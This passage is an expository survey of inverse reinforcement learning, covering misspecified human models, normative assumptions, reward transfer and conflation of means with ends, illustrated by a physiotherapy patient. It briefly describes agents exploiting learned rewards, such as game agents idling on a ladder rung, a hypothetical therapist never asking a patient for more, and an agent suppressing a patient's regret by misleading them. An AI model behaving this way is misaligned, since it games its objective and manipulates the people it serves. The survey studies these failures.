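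Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that a sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to include where people go wrong and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so the policy alone doesn't determine them. The conjecture depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is the shortest. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, and requires only a language in which a minus sign takes little code.

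The result doesn't make reward inference hopeless, because no designer builds an agent that considers every possible planner. But the agent does need an assumption as well as the behaviour it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which favours one pair of planner and reward over another even though both predict the same behaviour. In their example, someone at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, curses, blushes and looks at the floor. Most people would conclude that the speller wanted to get it right. To draw that conclusion, an agent has to assume that signs of shame or regret are evidence about goals and not just more behaviour to predict.

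The same assumption would help with the patient. If the patient says on Sunday that they should have exercised more, that is evidence against their having little to gain from exercise. But the agent has to use the remark as evidence rather than try to minimise expressions of regret, because it could do that by telling the patient that exercise doesn't matter.

### When a small error in the model is enough

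In practice, the designer picks a planner and hopes it is roughly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a person can depart from the assumed planner before an agent with unlimited data infers the wrong reward function.

If the reward function only has to identify the best policies, the softmax model tolerates any pattern of mistakes, as long as people take the best action in each state more often than any other. Occasional slips meet this condition, but mistakes that people make most of the time do not. The impatient patient skips on most evenings, so the softmax model will get the best action wrong if 0.9 is the right discount factor for judging the patient's interests.

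If the reward function has to rank all policies correctly, the only error the softmax model tolerates is a wrong rationality coefficient, which rescales the rewards. (A wrong coefficient did more harm in the earlier four-evening example because there was little data and the effort was fixed at 3.) A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error, and none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to.

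*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, and any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at least that far from the true one.

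The reason is that a discount factor works like an exchange rate between rewards at different times. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the change

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

moves reward from one step to another at that rate and leaves the behaviour of someone with discount factor $\gamma$ unchanged. For the patient, this means that adding 50 to tonight's reward and subtracting 100 from the next step's makes no difference at a discount factor of 0.5. Here are three reward functions for exercising that differ only in this way:

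| Reward tonight | Reward one step later | Value at 0.50 | Value at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 47 | −95 | −0.50 | −1.45 |
| −53 | 105 | −0.50 | 0.55 |

All three predict the same choices at 0.50, but at 0.51 they differ on whether the patient should exercise. Moving more reward would make the difference arbitrarily large.

Errors about the effects of actions cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a floor so slippery that a step to the right is equally likely to end up right, up-right or down-right. Two reward functions can both give an average reward of 1 for stepping right on this floor, yet on a dry floor one favours going right and the other going left. An agent that observes someone on the slippery floor can't tell which of the two reward functions that person has.

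Small errors in measuring behaviour can matter too. A patient for whom exercising has a net value of 0.01 will exercise on 50.25% of evenings, and a patient for whom it has a net value of −0.01 will exercise on 49.75%. No realistic amount of data would separate them, although they want opposite things. Ignoring tiny rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out, like the 47 and −95 in the table. On Skalse and Abate's scale, confusing these two patients counts as a complete failure. That seems harsh, since someone who is nearly indifferent loses very little from the mistake.

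These are all worst-case results, so they show that a bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is. It is very implausible that a patient gets 47 from tonight's exercises and loses 95 tomorrow. If the designer knows that the effort is 3 and has to infer only the benefit, using 0.51 instead of 0.50 gives 4.90 instead of 5. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the problem, but the true one must still be among them, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

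### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) presents a more hopeful case. It examines whether improving the model of the person reliably improves the inferred reward. But Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also show that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded choices, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, yet whose reward function the agent infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

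In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sees one choice. People whose reward parameter is very close to 0 have a bias that gives a billion times the usual weight to numbers in a tiny interval, which happens to contain the observed choice. Since the interval is narrow, the bias hardly changes their behaviour overall. But it makes a parameter near 0 by far the best explanation of this one choice, and an agent unaware of the bias will miss that explanation. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that were in the data.

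Their positive result limits the error under two conditions. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that the model predicts for the true parameters. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side averages the difference between the two policies over the states the person visits, so halving that difference halves the limit on the squared error. The number $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values.

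The first condition is that exactly one set of reward parameters fits the data best. The second, strong log-concavity, guarantees that $c$ is above zero. Roughly, it means that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate shouldn't make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

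The patient example meets both conditions if only the benefit is unknown. Suppose the designer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and considers benefits between 0 and 6. If the patient's true discount factor is 0.85 and the true benefit is 5, the agent infers 4.72, an error of 0.28, and the formula allows up to 0.56. If the true discount factor is 0.5, the agent infers 2.78, and the formula allows an error of up to 9.1, which is more than the whole range of benefits considered. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the model is fairly accurate.

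Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The agent had to infer the landing pad's position from their play, but the players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gradually shifted the agent's model of the players from near-perfect play towards that imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved.

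These results are encouraging, but the agent had to infer only a single number in each experiment, so large rewards could not cancel each other out. The experiments also improved the model by mixing in the players' own policy, which is an unusually smooth form of improvement. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward function, and that two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to opposite behaviour.

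The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different situations. A physiotherapy agent with one or two unknown quantities is closer to the case Hong and colleagues studied. An agent that uses a neural network to learn a reward for every state is closer to Skalse and Abate's case, and its designer has much less reason to expect that a slightly wrong model will do little harm.

### Putting impatience and ignorance into the model

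The most direct remedy is to write the likely mistakes into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had an agent infer people's preferences together with their beliefs and way of planning. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe the setup, simulated people walk around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Some stick to their plans. "Naive" people don't foresee that a nearby doughnut shop will divert them, while "sophisticated" people do. Each type may know which restaurants are open or be unsure, which makes six planners in all. The agent can then consider that someone who walked past the noodle shop may like noodles but have thought it was closed.

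The diversions come from hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by $1 + kd$ when it is $d$ steps away. Suppose a physiotherapy patient has $k = 1$, and exercising takes an effort of 3 and brings a benefit of 5 one step later. Tonight, exercising is worth $5/2 - 3 = -0.5$, so the patient exercises with probability 0.38. The evening before, the same session was worth $5/3 - 3/2 = 0.17$, so the patient slightly favoured doing it. An impatient patient with an exponential discount factor of 0.5 would have valued the session at −0.25 the evening before and wouldn't have planned to exercise.

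An agent that records plans as well as actions can therefore tell these two patients apart. It can also look for signs of sophistication. A patient who expects to give in to temptation tomorrow might arrange to exercise with a friend, while a naive one would see no need.

The normative assumption is that hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs belong to the planner, not the reward function, so buying the doughnut is a lapse. This is often reasonable, but the purchase could instead reflect what the person prefers. Someone might prefer doughnuts and plan to eat at the vegetarian café out of guilt.

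Armstrong and Mindermann point out that none of the six planners systematically works against the person's goals, so the inference unsurprisingly goes well. Even then, some of the conclusions are only that either the choices are very noisy or the person is naive, and very noisy choices look just like choices between restaurants that the person values almost equally. They don't mean this as a criticism, since their theorem shows that any method has to assume something.

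### Learning the mistakes from data

A handwritten list of biases will probably leave some out, so Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Mindermann and Armstrong describe an early version, in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors. Hong and colleagues report that the study concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

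Some of that knowledge can come from tasks where the agent already knows the rewards. Suppose a clinic offers the patient a voucher worth 5 tomorrow for a chore that takes an effort of 3 tonight, and the patient accepts 38% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, this acceptance rate implies a discount factor of 0.5. If the same discount factor applies to physiotherapy, the benefit of the exercises must be 5 rather than 2.78.

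The normative assumption is that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks. This is a strong assumption, because the parameters that Erev and colleagues fitted to a person's choices carried over poorly to slightly different conditions. Starting from a noisily rational planner also assumes that people are closer to pursuing their goals than to working against them. This makes the agent unlikely to conclude that the patient dreads recovery, although that explanation fits the data just as well.

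Other researchers let the agent infer what a person believes about the effects of their actions. Reddy and colleagues (2018) studied people who act on mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and Hong and colleagues report that explicitly learning these mistaken beliefs made the inferred rewards more accurate. Gong and Zhang (2020) estimated beliefs and rewards together, and showed that an agent that ignores false beliefs can infer the opposite of what someone wants. For example, a patient who wrongly thinks that exercise damages their shoulder will skip it to protect the shoulder. An agent that assumes the patient knows exercise helps may conclude that they want the shoulder to stay weak.

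Estimating a patient's goals and beliefs together doesn't automatically show whether they avoid the exercises because they have little to gain or because they doubt the exercises work. The agent needs a situation where these two explanations predict different choices. It could offer the same recovery, for the same effort and delay, through a treatment the patient trusts completely. A patient who wrongly doubts the exercises would accept 82% of the time, and a patient with little to gain would accept 38% of the time. The normative assumption is that people act sensibly on their beliefs and would want the agent to act on the facts, so avoiding the exercises is not itself one of their goals.

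### Mistaken beliefs affect every kind of feedback

Until recently there was little direct evidence that false beliefs distort the feedback people give to AI systems in tasks with several steps. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 211 participants. Participants helped plan a route for Elfie the Elf, who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Half read that the ground was firm, and half read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everybody. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they could not find out whether what they had read was true.

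Participants then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles. The obstacles were a form of off switch that stopped Elfie's plan and forced a new one from that point. The researchers scored how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than firm ground.

The instructions shifted this score by about one standard deviation. To estimate how much of the shift was due to participants' beliefs, the researchers asked them how likely Elfie was to slip on a path beside the holes. Changes in this rating accounted for 0.59 standard deviations on maps that looked grassy and 0.33 on maps that looked icy, or roughly half and a third of the total. The rest may reflect beliefs that one rating doesn't capture, or participants doing what they thought was expected of them. The estimates assume that nothing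 else influenced both the rating and the feedback, which random assignment of the instructions can't guarantee.

The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. This doesn't prove that the effects are equal, but it suggests that asking for a different kind of feedback won't remove the problem. Ghosal and colleagues' agent could avoid people's clumsy demonstrations by asking for comparisons, because the clumsiness affected only the demonstrations. A false belief about the ground affects both, as well as people's use of the off switch, which matters if they are supposed to use it to stop an agent that has misunderstood them.

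An agent that knows the ground is firm, and assumes the participant knows this too, would misread this feedback. If someone takes a route six steps longer to keep away from the edge, and each step loses 1 point, the agent would infer that they dislike edges enough to give up about 6 points. It might then avoid edges everywhere, even where the person knows the edges are safe. Shaheen and colleagues didn't run a reward-learning algorithm on the feedback, so the size of such errors in practice is unknown. The sample was also mostly students at one university, and the misunderstandings created by the instructions were much less subtle than most real ones. The study still strengthens the case for modelling beliefs, because it changed what people believed about the ground without changing what they were asked to achieve.

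### Foresight that depends on the situation

People may also fail to act on their goals because they don't look far enough ahead. A patient who thinks only three evenings ahead gives no weight to a recovery that is six weeks away, however much they want it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people consider the whole future, so it would wrongly infer from this patient's behaviour that they care little about recovering.

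Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, developed a method that lets foresight vary from moment to moment. It trains several planners on the same reward function, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps $h$ and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. A separate network then decides how much weight each planner gets in the current state:

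$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\pi^h(a \mid s)$$

The system learns the reward function by training two parts against each other. One is trained to distinguish the participants' actions from the planners', and the planners are trained to produce actions that it can't distinguish from the participants'.

The researchers applied the method to recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They tested it on road layouts and traffic scenarios that they had left out of the training. This table shows how often each model's most probable action was the one the participant took:

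| Model | Crossing a road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mix of depths that depends on the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

In the road-crossing task, using a single limited depth produced more than half of the improvement over the standard method. In the overtaking task, letting the mix depend on the situation produced nearly half of the improvement. Direct imitation predicted people best in both tasks, so the argument for this method has to be that it explains behaviour better.

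The evidence that the new method finds people's goals more accurately is weak. Its inferred rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Two runs of the new method with different random seeds correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the method altered the rewards only slightly more than repeating the training did. This is unsurprising, because the researchers gave all the planners equal weight while the system was learning the reward function and fitted the situation-dependent weights only afterwards. Those weights improved the predictions but could not have changed the inferred goals.

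It is also unclear whether the inferred depth measures how far ahead people think. In the overtaking task, drivers with higher scores for impulsive action shifted more towards deeper planning when there was a car ahead (correlation 0.42 after adjusting for how well they drove). In the crossing task, the corresponding correlation was −0.25 and not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues interpret both results as more impulsive people shifting further in the same direction as everyone else, but the shift in the overtaking task was only weakly reproducible between training runs. They suggest putting participants under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth falls, which would be a much better test than questionnaires.

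The normative assumption in this method is that a person's goals stay the same and only their foresight changes. A driver who starts to care more about safety when close to a truck would look just like one who starts to plan further ahead.

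## Building a reward function that holds in new situations

An inferred reward function summarises the choices a person made under particular conditions, and an agent that intervenes changes those conditions. The agent might offer the physiotherapy patient different exercises, or suggest a treatment they have never tried. A reward function that fitted the old choices can then mispredict what the patient will do or give a high score to something they don't want.

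Reward reconstruction means using inferred rewards and other evidence to build a full reward function that still works in new situations. Researchers also use the phrase loosely for tasks that don't involve working out what a person wants. *HOPE* (2023), which evaluates teaching and healthcare policies from old records, uses it to mean estimating a reward for each step. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) uses it to mean recovering clean rewards from corrupted ones.

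### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

The main obstacle is a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. This change, known as potential shaping, is the one that turned −3 and 5 into 47 and −95, and it leaves the optimal policy the same. The person gains the discounted potential of each state on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so over a whole path everything cancels except the potential of the first state. If $R'$ is the reward after the change,

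$$\sum_t \gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first state is the same whatever the person does next, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, no other change is sure to preserve the optimal policy unless the designer knows something about the environment.

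People's mistakes don't help the agent detect shaping either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that an agent can't tell a reward function from a shaped version of it, even if it knows exactly how often a softmax chooser takes each action, mistakes included.

A version of the patient with three states (evening, loose shoulder and stiff shoulder) shows why this matters. Exercising in the evening leads to a loose shoulder the next morning, and skipping leads to a stiff one. After either morning comes another evening. The patient has a discount factor of 0.9, loses 3 by exercising and gains 5 from a loose shoulder.

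Now set the potential of a loose shoulder to 5 and the other two to 0. Exercising earns −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, and the loose shoulder earns 5 − 5 = 0. The original patient puts up with the exercises for the sake of the shoulder, while the shaped one enjoys exercising and doesn't care about the shoulder. Both exercise on 82% of evenings. Then a doctor gives the patient an injection that keeps the shoulder loose whether or not they exercise:

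| Reward function | Chance of exercising before | Net value of exercising after | Chance of exercising after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise −3, loose shoulder 5 | 0.82 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Exercise 1.5, loose shoulder 0 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

An agent with the second reward function would keep urging the patient through exercises that no longer do anything.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The full formula gives 4.5 for skipping and then waking with a loose shoulder, which would have corrected the advice. But that never happened before the injection, so the agent had no data on it and credited the reward to exercising. The example uses both shaping and rewards for events that never occur, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves are the two things that behaviour in a fixed environment leaves open.

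Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give an action any expected reward wherever that action's consequences have changed. The proof works only if rewards can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, as in the example with rewards of 47 and −95. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this problem affects every model of behaviour whose predictions don't change when the reward is shaped.

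### What helps a reward carry over

One remedy is to let rewards depend only on the state. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) trains a network to distinguish an expert's actions from a learning agent's. It splits the network's score into a reward for the state and a shaping term, which absorbs the part that depends on the old environment. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, any state-only reward that explains the behaviour is correct up to a constant, so it works under any dynamics.

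In one test, the researchers learned a state-only reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on that reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy copied from the healthy robot scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. The learned reward therefore still worked in the changed body, but the agent scored only about 41% as much as the one trained on the true reward. The demonstrations came from a trained program, which probably makes more regular choices than a person.

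Restricting rewards to states does harm when people care about what they do as well as where they end up. An agent with this restriction would explain the patient's exercising by assigning a reward of 1.67 to a loose shoulder and ignoring the effort. After the injection, it would predict exercise on 50% of evenings, which is better than 82% but still far from 5%. In their study of road crossing and overtaking, Kim and colleagues instead fixed the shaping term at zero. That alone doesn't rule out shaping, because a reward attached to actions can absorb it, as the patient's did.

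Observing the same person under different dynamics works better. After the injection, exercising has no consequence other than the effort, so the patient's choices reveal the effort directly. The agent can then substitute that effort of 3 into the earlier choices and get a benefit of (1.5 + 3)/0.9 = 5. Two environments can be enough, but they have to differ in the right way, and observing people takes up their time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent choose where to observe.

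Their algorithm first cycles through every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how strongly choices there would respond to a change in each part of the reward function. It picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts whose estimates are least certain, observes the expert there, and repeats. In their experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The error falls roughly as one over the number of rounds, regardless of how many environments are available.

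The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the relevant features and the rationality coefficient, and that the reward stays fixed across environments. It also suits a robotics laboratory, where changing the friction of an object takes almost no effort. To learn how much a patient dislikes exercising, a health app can vary the length, timing and difficulty of sessions, but nobody would give the patient an injection for this purpose.

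Data from other patients can fill some of the gaps. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools data from agents with different rewards in the same environment, so that no single agent has to visit every state. This could help with a patient who has never had a flare-up, if others have. The method assumes that everyone's rewards are mixtures of a small number of shared components, so it would work poorly for a patient with an unusual reason for wanting to recover.

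The agent could also ask people to compare short pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind would reveal the reward of every possible step, including any shaping. This holds only if people judge each piece by the rewards of the steps in it, and there is good reason to think they don't.

### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who watches two clips, one of a patient exercising and one of a patient on the sofa, will probably prefer the first because of what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), people judge a clip by the rewards it contains plus the value of its final state, meaning all the reward they expect to follow. Standard methods for learning from comparisons count only the rewards inside the clip.

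If the clips each last one step and begin in the same state, the person's preference depends only on where they end. The learning method takes the value of the final state for its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two. They say that a learned reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\kappa$ if, after rescaling and adding a constant,

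$$\hat r = (1-\kappa)\, r + \kappa V$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V$ the value of each state under the best policy.

Rewarding progress through potential shaping can do little harm, or even help, because shaping takes the potential back when the agent leaves a state. Conflation doesn't take it back, so an agent can collect the reward for a promising state again and again by staying there.

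The paper shows the damage with its own three-state example. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent trying to leave it has a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step of reaching an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$ and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy always heads for the goal and earns an average of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$ per step.

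With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.97 per step. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99, because the hard part is getting out of the common state. Mixing in a little over 2% of the value function is enough to make staying in the intermediate state look best. The agent stays there permanently and earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. If it learns from one-step comparisons, this happens for any $M$ above about 1.01.

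The problem occurs because the agent can't return to the rewarding state often, but can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only as a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues point to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues had to use a ladder to get a key. With a learned reward function, the agents stayed on the top rung. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder could fail in the same way. It could learn from transcripts that asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is good, and never ask for longer, because a cured patient would bring it no further reward.

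The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and the researchers think their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. The therapist is hypothetical, and a well-intentioned provider would fix the problem once they noticed it. But the video game shows that learned rewards can have this effect in practice, and the 2% figure suggests that a method that separates means from ends fairly well may still not be good enough.

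An obvious correction is to give the learning method the same account of how people judge clips. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) do this in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* and show that an agent can recover people's goals even when their beliefs about the environment are wrong. Two of their simulated people share a goal, but only one believes that a robot can move through walls. The method needs real people to judge clips in roughly the way it assumes, which experiments would have to test.

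### Inferring values from other values

People's choices will never reveal everything they care about, however good the method for learning from those choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had a chance to show this preference, but anyone can predict it, even for a stranger, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everybody values. De Font-Reaulx proposes giving agents the same ability by having them represent why a person values something as well as how much.

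In the simplest version, the value of an outcome $o$ is its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus its effect on the chances of other outcomes $x_i$ that the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \big[V(x_i) - V(\neg x_i)\big]\,\big[P(x_i \mid o) - P(x_i \mid \neg o)\big]$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose the patient values recovery at 10 and thinks the exercises raise the chance of it from 30% to 80%. The exercises are then worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 as a means, and 2 after subtracting the effort of 3. If the patient believes that a new treatment would raise the chance to 90%, the agent can work out, without observing any choices, that the treatment is worth 6 to them, minus its unpleasantness.

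An agent can also infer a person's goal from the action they take to reach it. Someone who gets a flu vaccine probably wants to avoid the flu, and so will probably value other ways of avoiding it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may instead assign reward to vaccination itself, which gives the agent no reason to suggest anything else that prevents flu.

The backward direction is less secure, since people also get vaccinated to keep a job or to please a spouse. Errors multiply in the forward direction, so an agent that overestimates each of four links by 20% ends up with about twice the true value. People may also keep valuing something after their original reason for it is gone. The paper offers a philosophical argument and a formula but no experiment, so it is unclear how long such chains can get before the predictions become useless. It also leaves open what an agent should do when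 a value rests on a false belief, as with someone who values smoking because they think it is harmless.

### Taking assumptions from language models

To separate a person's goals from their mistakes, an agent needs normative assumptions that it can't infer from behaviour alone. Nobody has written these assumptions down in full, but people apply them whenever they explain each other's behaviour, and language models have learned from many such explanations. One proposal is therefore to get the assumptions from a language model.

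The agent can infer what a person wants by listing candidate goals in words, using the model to estimate how likely the person's behaviour would be under each, and applying Bayes' rule. This may be better than asking the model for the goal directly, which relies on text that links what somebody did to what they must have wanted. Such text is fairly rare and usually incomplete, and behaviour is easier to describe than goals. Suppose the patient skips on Saturday and apologises on Sunday. The model gives this a 30% chance for a patient who wants to recover but struggles in the evenings, and 5% for one who doesn't much care. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 86%.

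A planner can't tell from a phrase such as "wants to recover" how much pain recovery is worth, though, and turning the phrase into numbers brings back much of the original problem. A person's real goals may also be too complicated to put into text. And the assumptions a model picks up may be common but wrong. In the gambling study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o inferred preferences much as people did, but people tend to expect others to be more rational than they are. An agent can test the model's predictions of behaviour, but not the judgement that skipping on Saturday was a lapse.

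### Which human quantity to aim for

Even perfect inference would leave the designer to decide what to infer. For the patient, the candidates could favour different things:

| Quantity | What it might favour |
|---|---|
| The signal that drives learning | Less pain tonight |
| Desires | Skipping tonight and recovering by spring |
| Considered preferences | Exercising on most evenings, resting when exhausted |
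| Welfare | Whatever is best for the patient, perhaps a scan they have never thought of |

The philosopher Patrick Butlin examines the first candidate in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. He starts from the premise that an AI agent should derive its objectives from what individual people value. People value things in several ways, through their choices, their desires and the learning processes in their brains, so the designer has to choose among them. Butlin's second premise is that a set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for them. A target fails this test if it would favour a life of simulated experiences or electrical stimulation of the brain.

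The third premise defines a human reward function, which for Butlin is an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when learning. Food and some social interactions count as good, and injury counts as bad. The function doesn't include ice cream or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value them. (Elsewhere in inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function is only the score that best explains someone's choices.) The innate function is an attractive target because a person's other values develop from it and depend on their circumstances.

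Butlin thinks a life with a lot of this reward might be good in important ways. It would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It seems to lack knowledge and achievement, but some researchers hold that progress in learning is itself rewarding, which would supply at least part of them. Such a life would also include good relationships if high social reward requires real friends. But if a convincing imitation of friendship produces the same reward, an agent has no reason to prefer the real thing.

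Butlin then gives three reasons for pessimism. First, in standard theory the reward signal reaches the learner from outside, but a brain has to generate its own signal from what it perceives. On one view, the learner is therefore something inside the mind, and stimulating the brain directly would produce a high-reward life. Second, if pleasure is the same thing as reward, any sufficiently pleasant life scores highly, including a simulated one. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward. Third, people seem to have several learning systems, which may use different reward functions, and the whole framework may be a poor model of human choice.

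A designer could try to avoid the first two problems by counting only real events in the world. This would require a separate view of what is good for people, to decide which events count as real food or real friendship. The third problem is more serious because there may be no single reward function to infer.

*Two notions of a goal* gives a more general reason for doubt, distinguishing the states an agent pursues from the measure that trained it to pursue them. For example, someone may want ice cream because of the biological signal it once produced, without wanting the signal itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that reward shapes what artificial agents learn to do and doesn't measure how good outcomes are.

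Desires are closer to what people would recognise as their own goals, but they include mistaken ones, such as the desire to smoke in someone who doesn't know the risks. Considered preferences filter out some of these mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences of any kind represent human values adequately. Using welfare as the target avoids that objection, but somebody has to decide what is good for the patient, who may disagree. For a physiotherapy agent, considered preferences are probably the best practical target, because the agent can ask the patient about them and the patient can correct the agent.

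### The inversion problem

Most deployed systems predict behaviour, such as clicks, instead of targeting any of these quantities. Their designers hope that the behaviour reveals what people want. But the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so the system has to infer that state from the behaviour. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem.

Suppose the physiotherapy app can show either a story about a terrible injury or tonight's exercise video. On 80% of evenings the patient scrolls without thinking, and opens the story 60% of the time when the app shows it and the video 10% of the time. On the other evenings the patient thinks first, and opens the story 5% of the time and the video 70%. Overall, the patient opens the story 49% of the time and the video 22%. A system that chooses the item with more predicted clicks will show the story, even if its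 predictions are perfect, while one that infers which state the patient is in and gives more weight to choices made after thinking will show the video.

But the same click rates would also fit a patient who always thinks first and likes injury stories. The app can easily check its predictions of clicks, but if it misjudges the patient's state of mind, it can end up patronisingly refusing to give them what they want. It needs other evidence, such as how quickly the patient clicked or what they planned on Sunday for the week ahead. It must also assume that the Sunday plan deserves more weight than the Tuesday click, which the patient could confirm or reject if asked.

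## Planning actions and incentives from the model

An agent can use a model of a person to choose its own actions, to set incentives, or to change how the person weighs a decision. Each use requires predicting how the person will respond. How much the agent must also know about the person's reasons depends on whether it only has to change their behaviour or has to benefit them.

### Planning through a driver's response

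*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents the planning method behind the car that merged in front of people. In principle, a car and a driver are playing a game in which neither knows the other's reward function. Solving such a game takes far too much computation, there may be several solutions, and people don't drive by solving games. Sadigh and colleagues therefore assume that the driver can tell what the car will do over the next few moments and responds in the way that maximises their own reward function.

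Let $x$ be the current positions and speeds, $u_R$ the car's planned steering and acceleration, and $u_H$ the driver's. With $R_H$ for the driver's reward and $R_R$ for the car's,

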